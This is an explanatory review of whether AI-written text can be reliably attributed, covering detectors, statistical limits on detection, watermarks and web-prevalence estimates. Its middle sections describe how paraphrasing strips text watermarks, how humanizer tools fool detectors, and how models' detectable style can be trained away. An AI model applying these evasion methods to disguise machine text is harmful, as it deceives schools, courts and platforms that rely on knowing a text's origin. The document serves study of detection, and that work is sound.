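# If AI-written text can never be reliably attributed: consequences for platforms, courts, schools and AI research

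## What it means to attribute a text, and what depends on it

To attribute a text is to establish whether a person, an AI, or both wrote it. This became an everyday problem after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Below, "AI text" means any text whose wording a language model produced or substantially rewrote. Schools rely on attribution when they grade homework, and courts rely on it when someone disputes who wrote a message. Online platforms use it to keep out automated accounts, and AI developers use it to choose training text for their next models.

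### One essay, three questions

A teacher who wonders where a homework essay came from may be asking whether it resembles machine prose, whether a machine produced it, or whether the student wrote it under the stated conditions. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, warns that it is easy to go from noticing a resemblance to making an accusation, and that each step along the way needs its own evidence.

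Judging resemblance requires only the essay and something to compare it with. Detectors are software that makes this comparison, guessing from the wording alone whether a text is AI text. Some are models trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a given language model. If the model gave each successive word a probability of one in twenty, the text has a perplexity of 20. Less probable words would make it higher. Machine prose tends to score low because language models pick words that such models rate as likely. But many people also write predictable prose. Schnell mentions writers working in a second language and technical fields with standard phrasing.

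A detector's true positive rate is the share of AI texts it correctly flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. Both describe how well it performs on texts whose origin is already known. Neither rate gives the probability that a flagged essay is AI text, because that also depends on how common AI text is among the essays checked.

To ask whether a machine produced an essay is to ask how the text came about. Its resemblance to machine writing is some evidence, but the same sentences can be produced in very different ways, and an edit history or a chatbot's logs are usually better evidence. The answer also depends on what counts as machine-produced. A writer might ask an AI only to fix the grammar, write every sentence from an AI outline, or rebuild each paragraph of a machine draft. Detectors disagree about such cases. Visokay, Pan and colleagues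 (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested two detectors on 258 texts that people had written with current language models. One flagged 94% of the texts and the other 34%. Neither figure is simply an error, because the two detectors define "AI text" differently.

To decide whether a student wrote an essay under the stated conditions, a school has to establish who wrote it and whether the student followed the rules. A student can be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, and an essay bought from a classmate breaks the rules even if none of it is machine-written. The relevant evidence is supervised writing, dated drafts, or a conversation in which the student defends the argument and extends it to a new case.

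In October 2026, days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who recount the case, knew of no conclusive finding. The organisers needed to know how the story was written, but the detector could only assess how closely it resembled AI-generated text.

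### Why text is harder to attribute than an image

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator builds into its output so that others can recognise it later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that text watermarks are usually slight biases in word choice, and image watermarks are subtle patterns over the pixels. An image has millions of pixel values that can shift a little without anyone noticing, but a short essay has only a few hundred words, and changing many of them changes the sense. Image watermarks therefore tend to last better. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one image watermark survives more than 99% of common edits and another survives printing and photographing, while one of the standard text schemes is easily damaged by paraphrasing and another needs a long text to work.

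Attached data works no better. A camera or an image generator can add a signed record of origin to a file, and C2PA is an existing standard for such records. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a user can easily remove the record before posting, so its absence means little unless nearly everything carries one. Social media platforms also routinely strip such data from images on upload, but an image without its record may still carry a mark in its pixels. Text is often separated from its file, because people paste paragraphs into emails or retype them, and then only the words are carried over.

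Human and machine wording also mix freely, even within a single phrase. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, find no consistent definition of what detectors are supposed to detect. They argue that the line between human and machine text blurs as people edit machine output and start to write like chatbots themselves. And much of the text people care about is short. One of the detectors Visokay and colleagues used needs at least 50 words, which rules out most comments and many reviews.

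### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that no reader or program can reliably tell from the words of a text alone whether a person, an AI or both wrote it, and that no future detector will be able to either. A detector could still be right often, perhaps most of the time, but someone who has only the text could not know when it is right.

Researchers disagree about whether AI-written text can ever be reliably attributed. Some hold that detection remains achievable unless human and machine writing become completely indistinguishable, while others have tried to prove mathematically that perfect detection is impossible. Geng and Poibeau, who collect these positions, suspect that the disagreement is less about technique than about how much human editing each side assumes. The hypothesis that reliable attribution is impossible also covers watermarks, because a watermark is part of the wording.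 A watermark that survived editing and that every operator used would refute the hypothesis.

Even if the hypothesis is true, people can still establish a good deal about a text. A teacher who watched a student write an essay knows who wrote it, whatever its style. Drafts and edit histories can also be evidence of authorship, but weaker evidence; Schnell adds that even a valid cryptographic signature on such a record does not show that the recorded history is true or complete. A customer who receives a letter from a bank mostly wants to know that the bank sent it and stands behind it, and a signature can show that even if a model drafted every word. Readers can also look up a citation or rerun a calculation without knowing who or what wrote the text.

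### How much AI text there is

Visokay and colleagues made the most careful estimate for the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

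AI text is unevenly spread across sites. The share is 11.6% on the most central sites, those to which many other well-connected sites link, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. It is 27.5% on the least central, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The share is 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, though the second figure is less reliable because the detector misses far more AI text in other languages. The sample excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and many of the large social media platforms, so these figures don't apply to posts and comments.

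Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure from a simpler count in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They ran one detector over 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of them, without correcting for the detector's errors or dropping pages with little text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the same detector would flag 13 to 19% of all English pages if they did not apply their own filter, which accounts for only part of the difference between the two estimates. The Pew Research Center, which published the simpler count, reports a share of 35% among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, but notes that only 10 to 15% of pages have a date.

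In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector over 186,000 articles that some 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing. The flagged share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. In a hand-checked sample of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed any use of AI. The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Fact-checking would have caught the errors in both groups without a detector.

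All of these counts rely on detectors from one company, Pangram Labs, where some of the newspaper audit's authors work. The counts' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent detectors would be.

### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

A raw count of flags goes wrong in two directions. It includes human pages that the detector flagged by mistake, and it leaves out AI pages that the detector missed. Anyone who knows the detector's two rates can undo both errors. The flagged share equals the true share of AI text times the true positive rate, plus the human share times the false positive rate. Solving for the true share gives:

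true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 2% and a true positive rate of 90% flags 24% of a set of pages. The true share of AI text is (24 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 22/88, which is 25%. In a set of 1,000 pages, 250 would then be AI text, and the detector would catch 225 of them. It would also wrongly flag 15 of the 750 human pages, for a total of 240 flags, which matches the 24% flagged.

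A detector's error rates are hard to measure. Text from before ChatGPT can be used to estimate the false positive rate, since nearly every flag on it is a mistake. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, did this with computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. One of their two methods, based on word frequencies, put the AI share at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the rest, when the true figures must have been close to zero. Without correcting for these false positives, they would have exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of paper in later years.

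Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the same idea, with error rates that vary by language, length and type of site. Their main detector, set to a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts, flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages and 28.5% of bilingual web pages from before 2022. A newer commercial detector flagged just 2 of 20,100 such pages, so the earlier flags were almost certainly mistakes, and false positives look manageable for now on long web pages.

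However, the formula fails as the gap between the two rates closes. The table shows this for hypothetical detectors of decreasing quality.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged if 25% is AI text | Flagged if 50% is AI text | Shift in the estimate if the flagged share is off by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 24% | 46% | 1.1 points |
| 60% | 10% | 22.5% | 35% | 2 points |
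| 30% | 20% | 22.5% | 25% | 10 points |
| 22% | 20% | 20.5% | 21% | 50 points |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | no estimate possible |

In the last row, the detector flags a fifth of the texts in any pile, regardless of how many are AI-written, so the formula divides by zero. Just before that point, it can give impossible results. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula returns a negative share when the flagged share falls below the false positive rate.

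One detector has already come close to this. Binoculars, a perplexity-based program that Visokay and colleagues used as their second instrument, caught between 34% and 73% of AI text on benchmarks. But in their calibration for web pages from before 2022, the gap between its true and false positive rates was between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the kind of page, which made it about as informative as a coin toss. Even with a good detector, a rise in flags from one year to the next may come from more AI text or from the detector flagging more human text. The headline estimate assumes that the main detector's error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. When the researchers let the false positive rate vary freely over time in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the period ranged from 9% to 22%.

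It may still be possible to estimate how much AI text a large collection contains when single texts can't be judged reliably. The detector in the third row of the table would be nearly useless against one student, but it could give a rough total over a million pages if someone had measured well how often it flags AI text and how often it flags human text. Measuring those rates takes fresh text of known origin, which becomes scarce once nobody can sort new writing by reading it. If the hypothesis holds fully, so that every detector flags AI and human text at the same rate, no one could tell whether 24% or 80% of the text on the web was AI-written.

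### The positions

There are four main views on how to respond to the difficulty of attributing text, and some people hold more than one. The first is that better detectors and watermarks can preserve attribution. The second is that institutions should certify the person, so that readers know a real human is behind an account. The third is that institutions should certify the writing, using signatures and records gathered as the text is written. The fourth is that everyone should stop relying on a text's origin and judge it by its content.

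## The case that wording alone cannot show origin

Pessimists about attribution can calculate how often even the best possible detector must fail. Their calculation covers any program that sees only the words, including programs nobody has built yet, so better engineering cannot reduce the error rate below that minimum.

### The smallest possible error

Schnell starts by imagining two lotteries over all possible essays. In the human lottery, each essay x has a probability P_H(x), the chance that a human writer produces exactly that essay. In the AI lottery, its probability is P_A(x). Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a lottery, draws one essay from it and gives it to a detector. The detector has the exact values of both probabilities for every essay, which no real detector could have.

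The detector's best policy is to name the lottery in which the text is more probable. It is wrong whenever the text came from the other one. Each text therefore adds half of the smaller probability to the error, because the coin picks each lottery half the time:

smallest error = ½ × the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of P_H(x) and P_A(x)

That sum is the overlap between the lotteries. The total variation distance, or TV, is 1 minus the overlap, so it runs from 0 for identical lotteries to 1 for lotteries with no text in common. Substituting gives:

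smallest error = (1 − TV) / 2

Suppose only three essays were possible. People write them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the AI with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The smaller probabilities for each essay are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to an overlap of 0.7, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3. Even the best possible detector is wrong 35% of the time.

The error is zero only if TV is 1, which would mean that no text a person might write could come from an AI. Hardly anyone would claim that about ordinary prose, so some error is certain. But the error could be as small as one in a billion, and the pessimists' argument requires a large overlap between human and AI text.

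### Limits on a detector's rates

The same model limits the true and false positive rates. A detector flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate is the total probability of that set in the AI lottery, and its false positive rate is the total in the human lottery. The gap between the rates is widest when the detector flags exactly those texts that are more probable in the AI lottery. In the example that is only the last essay, and the gap is 50% − 20%, or 0.3, which is again TV. This holds in general, because what the AI lottery has in excess of the human one is everything outside the overlap. So for every detector:

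true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

A school can catch 90% of AI essays while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance between AI and human essays is at least 0.89, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this rule to limit AUROC, a common summary of a detector's quality. Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random AI text scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. That curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal. The area out of reach is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and subtracting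 it from the whole square leaves:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595.

| TV | Smallest error | Highest AUROC | Highest true positive rate if the false positive rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1% |

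A detector at the AUROC limit of 0.875 misses about half of all AI texts if it is allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of human ones.

The watermarking researcher John Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected that TV is in fact close to 1. A model picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. A prompt can therefore produce at most as many texts as there are seeds, and a person would almost never write one of them by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector could exploit this only by working out the seed, which no program can do in a reasonable time if the user picks the seed at random. The distance that matters in practice is the one a feasible program can measure.

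### Whether training closes the gap

Pessimists expect TV to fall because developers train language models to predict human text. The better a model predicts, the closer its probabilities come to those of human writing. The remaining gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how much more surprising human text is to the model than it would be to a perfect predictor. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, connects it to TV through a standard result, Pinsker's inequality:

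TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the KL divergence between AI and human text shrinks to zero, the total variation distance does too. Ganie concludes that detection works only until models write enough like humans, and that developers intend to reach that point. Some features of current models prevent a perfect match, but Ganie expects better designs to keep narrowing the gap.

However, the inequality guarantees a low TV only when the match is extremely close. For a TV of at most 0.1, KL must be no more than 0.02 for the whole text. Divergence adds up word by word, so the average in a 500-word essay could be only 0.00004 per word. At 0.01 per word, the total is 5 and the upper limit on TV is 1.58, which rules nothing out because TV cannot exceed 1. A model can predict the next word very well and still leave a detectable difference over a full essay.

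The direct evidence that better models lower total variation distance (TV) is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution in a toy language with three-word texts. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with human web text and found that the distance fell as the model size increased. To make that calculation possible, they had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups. Grouping words can only hide differences, so the true distances were at least as large as the estimates.

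Prediction is also only the first stage of training. Developers then train the resulting "base model" on sample answers and human preferences to make it a helpful assistant. This later stage, called post-training, makes its prose less like human writing. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from news, college essays, opinion pieces, fiction and scientific abstracts. Pangram's detector flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. Part of the gap arose because the two kinds of model received the openings in different formats. But when the researchers used one format for three pairs of models, the flag rate was still 31 to 90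 percentage points higher for the post-trained versions.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found the same contrast with the same two detectors. They conclude that current detectors mostly pick up traces of post-training and local context, not a trait that all machine text shares.

So AI-written text does not automatically converge with human writing. The assistants most people use have a recognizable style, which helps detectors identify their text. Base models lack this style, but they write worse. In Anand and colleagues' comparisons, a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained text for fluency about 94% of the time.

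Models may be able to keep that quality without the style, though. Anand and colleagues tried to suppress the style in eleven post-trained models. Pangram's flag rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of them, by 36 points for one and by less than 10 points for the other three. The judge rated the results somewhat below the models' normal output but above that of the base models, and human raters agreed in a small check. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that developers could train away much of what detectors recognize.

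### Human writing is not one distribution

The two-lottery model treats all human writing as one source. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language hardly draw from the same lottery. AI text also varies with the model, its version and the prompt. A general-purpose detector has to work for every pairing of human and AI source, and success with one pairing is little evidence that it will work for the rest.

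Schnell contrasts two studies to show how much the setting matters. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of them as AI-written. Jiang and colleagues (2024) built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardized American test. Those detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers.

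Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a limit from this variety that would hold even if AI models never improved again. A teacher usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, so the detector has to apply one standard to everybody. Take any group of students, pool their essays, and let TV be the distance between that pool and AI output. The rule for the two rates then gives:

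the group's false positive rate ≥ true positive rate − TV

Suppose the pooled essays of second-language students have a total variation distance of 0.3 from AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least half of the essays these students write themselves, even if it flags almost nobody else. If the school limits false positives for this group to 1%, the detector can catch at most 31% of AI essays.

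The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this distance for a real group of students. Garland's own example is less convincing. It assumes that a tenth of students each write within 0.05 of AI output, so a detector that catches 80% of AI essays would wrongly flag at least 7.5% of all human essays. But one student's writing varies much less than an AI's output, so the distance between them is probably large. The group version avoids this problem because a detector that doesn't know who wrote an essay has to allow for the whole group's range of writing.

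The distance also depends on the assignment. Garland expects more overlap in a 500-word summary of a set article, where everyone has to say much the same thing, than in an essay about personal experience.

### Where AI text begins

The two lotteries also depend on someone being able to sort texts into human and AI, but researchers have no agreed definition of AI text. One definition that Geng and Poibeau collect covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which could include an essay after a grammar check. In practice, detector developers mostly use the output of simple, direct prompts, which is only part of what models can write. Because people also pick up chatbots' habits, Geng and Poibeau expect the gap between human and AI writing to narrow further, though not to vanish.

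Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the definition of AI text matters. They had 99 people write essays and scientific pieces in an editor that recorded every edit, prompt and AI suggestion. After they removed texts with long passages pasted in from elsewhere, 362 remained, about a quarter of them written without AI. On average, half of the wording came from an AI, and a text of about 460 words switched between human and AI wording 23 times.

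Because the researchers knew where every word came from, they could label the same texts in several ways. They distinguish seven definitions of the detection task. Some cover whole documents, some cover single sentences, and others cover only sentences that break a given policy or phrases that don't occur in a body of human writing.

The researchers scored the detectors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. Pangram scored 0.93 and GPTZero 0.91 at finding documents in which at least half the wording came from AI. The researchers then tried a rule that a university might adopt, under which writers may ask an AI only to polish their language. Whether a sentence breaks this rule depends on what the writer asked for, which its wording doesn't reveal. Both detectors scored about 0.25 at finding the sentences that broke it.

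A detector's measured performance can also depend on how much AI wording a document must contain to count as "AI text". When Dycke and colleagues varied this cutoff between 10% and 50%, the F1 score of one simple detector changed by 0.07 on one collection of texts and by 0.8 on another.

When texts have mixed authorship, the formulas have no single total variation distance to use, because each definition of "AI-written" sorts the same texts differently and produces its own distance. Dycke and colleagues still consider reliable detection feasible, but they want researchers to state their definition and cutoff every time.

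### What rewriting does

Someone who wants to hide the use of AI can also have the text rewritten. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues tested this on passages of about 300 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. A watermark detector with a 1% false positive rate caught 99.8% of the AI passages before rewriting and fewer than 20% after repeated rewriting. Human raters judged that about 70% of the rewrites preserved the content well. The models that wrote the passages had at most 13 billion parameters, and both models and detectors have changed a great deal since. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under strong assumptions about human writing, repeated rewriting moves the distribution of machine text towards that of human text.

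Companies now sell humanizers, programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, audited 11 commercial humanizers using the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard. Each tool had rewritten the same 33 AI-written texts, including essays, business emails and news articles. Seven commercial detectors had scored every result, and their average probability that a text was human ranged from 0.13 for the least effective tool to 0.96 for the most effective.

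Wang and colleagues tested whether facts survived the rewriting. Their program listed the numbers, dates, names of people and organizations, and quoted passages in each original, then looked for them in the rewrite. Twenty of the 33 originals contained at least one such item. Each tool changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of those texts. The tools altered quotations most often. No tool kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word, though 9 of the 15 were sample phrases or similar text rather than anyone's actual statements. If only numbers and names are counted, the tools altered between 11% and 58% of the texts, and 10 of the 11 tools altered at least a fifth. Another AI system checked a sample of the program's reports and agreed with 84% of them, so some of the reported alterations are false alarms. The program also misses cases where a number survives but now describes something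 else.

For the detection test, the researchers took 92 passages of American government prose, had AI models redraft each one, and ran the drafts through an open humanizer. The humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names but reworded most of the quotations, the majority of which were real statements by named people. The table shows how well five detectors told the human originals from each kind of AI version. Jev is a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a set of options, and the researchers asked it who had produced the text. The other four were built to detect AI text. Fast-DetectGPT, like Binoculars, relies on perplexity.

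| Detector | AUROC on AI drafts | AUROC on humanized drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| RoBERTa detector | 0.435 | 0.661 |

Humanizing made the two best detectors perform worse, while the three that had been close to guessing performed better. On the 38 passages from 2026, the perplexity-based detectors scored below 0.4 on the AI drafts, so they usually rated the AI version as more human than the original. Jev did much better, but at its default threshold it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI.

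These results cover one genre and one humanizer, and the researchers had told the AI models to write in a stereotypical AI style, which may have made the drafts easier to recognize. They did not test any commercial detector on these passages. Rewriting leaves some traces beyond the wording. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) recovered part of the lost accuracy by measuring a text's content separately from its expression.

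### The unknown distance

The theorems limit how well a detector can perform at a given total variation distance (TV), but they don't determine the TV itself. TV depends on the writers, models, tasks and definitions being compared, and it can increase with longer texts or with several texts from one source. Nobody can calculate it directly for full essays, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible essay.

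A successful detector gives a minimum for TV. Garland notes that if half the texts are human and half are AI, and a detector classifies a share a of them correctly, then TV is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% therefore means a TV of at least 0.8. We can't infer a maximum from a detector's failure, because a better detector might find differences that it missed.

In the humanizer audit, for example, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.654 on the humanized drafts. By the formula for AUROC, that implies a TV of at least 0.17, which would be compatible with a very large overlap. Jev's AUROC of 0.864 on the same passages raises the minimum to about 0.48, so it would have been wrong to infer from Binoculars' poor score that the passages were nearly indistinguishable.

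Most of the evidence that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is small comes from particular detectors failing on particular texts. The pessimists have proved that no detector can be reliable where human and AI wording overlap heavily. Their claim that the overlap is already heavy for most writing, or will become so, is a forecast about how developers train their models and how people write.

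## The case that attribution can be kept

Optimists accept the pessimists' theorems but reject their forecast that reliable attribution will become impossible. They point out that the best detectors almost never err on text that comes straight from a chatbot, and that even a small difference between human and AI wording can be detected with enough text from the same source. If that difference disappears, the companies that run the models could add a detectable mark to the text as the model writes it.

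### More text from one source

The limits in the previous section apply to a single text. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) asked what changes when the reader has many texts, such as all the posts from one social media account.

Their proof relies on counting flags. If the total variation distance (TV) between AI posts and human posts is 0.1, the best detector has a true positive rate 10 percentage points above its false positive rate, say 30% and 20%. One flag is weak evidence that an AI wrote the post. But over 400 posts from one account, the detector will flag about 120 if an AI wrote them all and about 80 if a person did, and chance usually moves those totals by less than 10. A cutoff of 100 flags will therefore misclassify such an account about 1% of the time.

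As the number of texts n grows, the two expected totals move apart in proportion to n, while the random scatter grows only with √n. The number of texts needed therefore rises as 1/TV². For a target AUROC of A, the paper's condition is:

n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − A)) / TV²

With a TV of 0.1 and a target of 0.95, this gives ln(40) / 0.01, or about 370 texts. The constant is a little too favorable, because the proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling from the previous section, when its AUROC may be as low as (1 + TV)/2. With that minimum, the same argument gives 2 ln(1 / (1 − A)) / TV², or about 600 texts.

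| TV for one text | Texts needed for an AUROC of 0.95, paper's formula | With the safer minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 41 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 370 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 1,480 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 37,000 | 60,000 |

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text. On news and encyclopedia passages and GPT-2 continuations, a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 when given one passage and 0.97 when given two from the same source. Paraphrasing the AI text with a program lowered a ready-made detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages. The generators in these tests are all several years old.

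The calculation assumes that all the texts share one origin and are independent. If an AI writes only a quarter of an account's posts, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size, and detection takes sixteen times as many posts. A teacher with one essay can treat its sentences as separate samples, as the paper sometimes does, but those sentences are hardly independent.

The independence assumption is a worse problem, because four hundred posts by one person all reflect that person's habits, which may be far from typical of human writing. If someone's ordinary style sets off the detector 30% of the time, the reader will conclude with great confidence that the account is a machine. More text reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for texts that depend on each other, which requires a larger n, but its guarantee fails when the dependence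 is too strong. If all the texts come from one writer and the TV is 0.1, it fails at a dependence of only 0.05 on their scale from 0 to 1.

Comparing the account with the same person's earlier writing would avoid this. Individual style seems to carry a lot of information. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time and without a list of candidates. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them. But this works only for people whose writing the model has probably seen in training. Given 91 stories by unfamiliar authors, an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named none of the writers.

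### Accuracy on unaltered text

One sample is usually enough to tell whether AI wrote a text, provided nobody has edited or disguised it. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, drawn from research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Neither detector made a mistake, but with samples of this size, a true error rate of up to about 1.5% could have gone unnoticed.

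Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English, which puts its false positive rate on such texts below about 0.03%. It caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written texts. A detector's true and false positive rates can differ by at most TV, so these results imply a TV of at least roughly 0.97 between the human and AI texts in the collection. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, but general-purpose models did about as well when asked who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of the 9,687 human texts and caught 97.3% of the AI ones.

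Epoch AI, a research institute with no such tie to a detector company, collected 495 passages by 99 established authors, all from before ChatGPT's release. Three leading models each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same subject from a plain prompt that named no author.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
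|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a test of three commercial detectors that had similar results. False positive rates were below 1%, while GPTZero missed up to 2% of AI-written texts and Pangram missed 2 to 4%. Accuracy varies by product, however. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* covers a trial in which some detectors recognized every human text as human and others failed on every one.

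Optimists can also point to improving accuracy. Desai and colleagues gave the same task to 72 models released since July 2024. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time; GPT-5.2, from late 2025, 75%; and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, 94%. Accuracy rose almost in step with the models' general ability. Pessimists expect better models to write more like people, but so far models have improved more at judging authorship. That improvement can't continue forever, because the total variation (TV) distance between human and AI text limits how accurate any reader can be.

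To check whether the models had remembered the test texts from their training, the researchers also tested them on 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

These tests leave out much of what people want to check. Documents in the largest one averaged 751 words, and Epoch AI's passages ran to about 500, so neither is much of a guide to how detectors perform on comments and short reviews. The false positive rates are for English. Visokay and colleagues found that an earlier version, Pangram 4, caught only about 71% of AI text in other languages. Epoch AI's imitation test covers one simple form of disguise, which got about a quarter of the scientific passages past each detector.

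Edited text is the largest omission. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on human texts that a model had polished or rewritten, because Pangram's makers and the compilers of the collections disagree about how much editing turns a human text into an AI one. Wang and colleagues report results from *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a benchmark that compares directly generated text with AI-rewritten human text. At a false positive rate of 1%, two open detectors caught 91 to 94% of the generated text but only 15 to 31% of the rewritten text.

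Clean samples also differ from what people find on the web. After their perfect result, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested 105 articles from seven sites that had published AI text, according to journalists. Pangram labelled 33 of them human-written and GPTZero 32. If every article was AI-written, which nobody could confirm, each detector missed about 30%. Some of the articles may well have been human-written, since both detectors labelled the same 23 that way. But they disagreed about another 19, so one detector was wrong about each of those.

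### How a watermark works

A detector has to find differences that the model's developer never intended. With a watermark, the operator creates the difference on purpose. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known design for text in 2023. At every step, the program that runs the model does the following:

1. It combines the word just written with a secret key, and uses the result to seed a pseudorandom number generator.
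2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a "green" share γ, often half, and a "red" remainder. Each preceding word produces a different split.
3. It raises the scores of the green words slightly and then picks the next word as usual.

The program now picks a green word more often when several words would fit, but the boost is too small to change the choice when only one does. The text looks like ordinary prose to a reader without the key.

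A reader with the key can reconstruct every split and count the green words. If the text has no watermark, each word has a chance γ of being green, so a text of T words contains γT green words on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count g lies above that average:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose a text has 200 words, half the vocabulary is green at each word, and 130 of the words turn out to be green. For unmarked text, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

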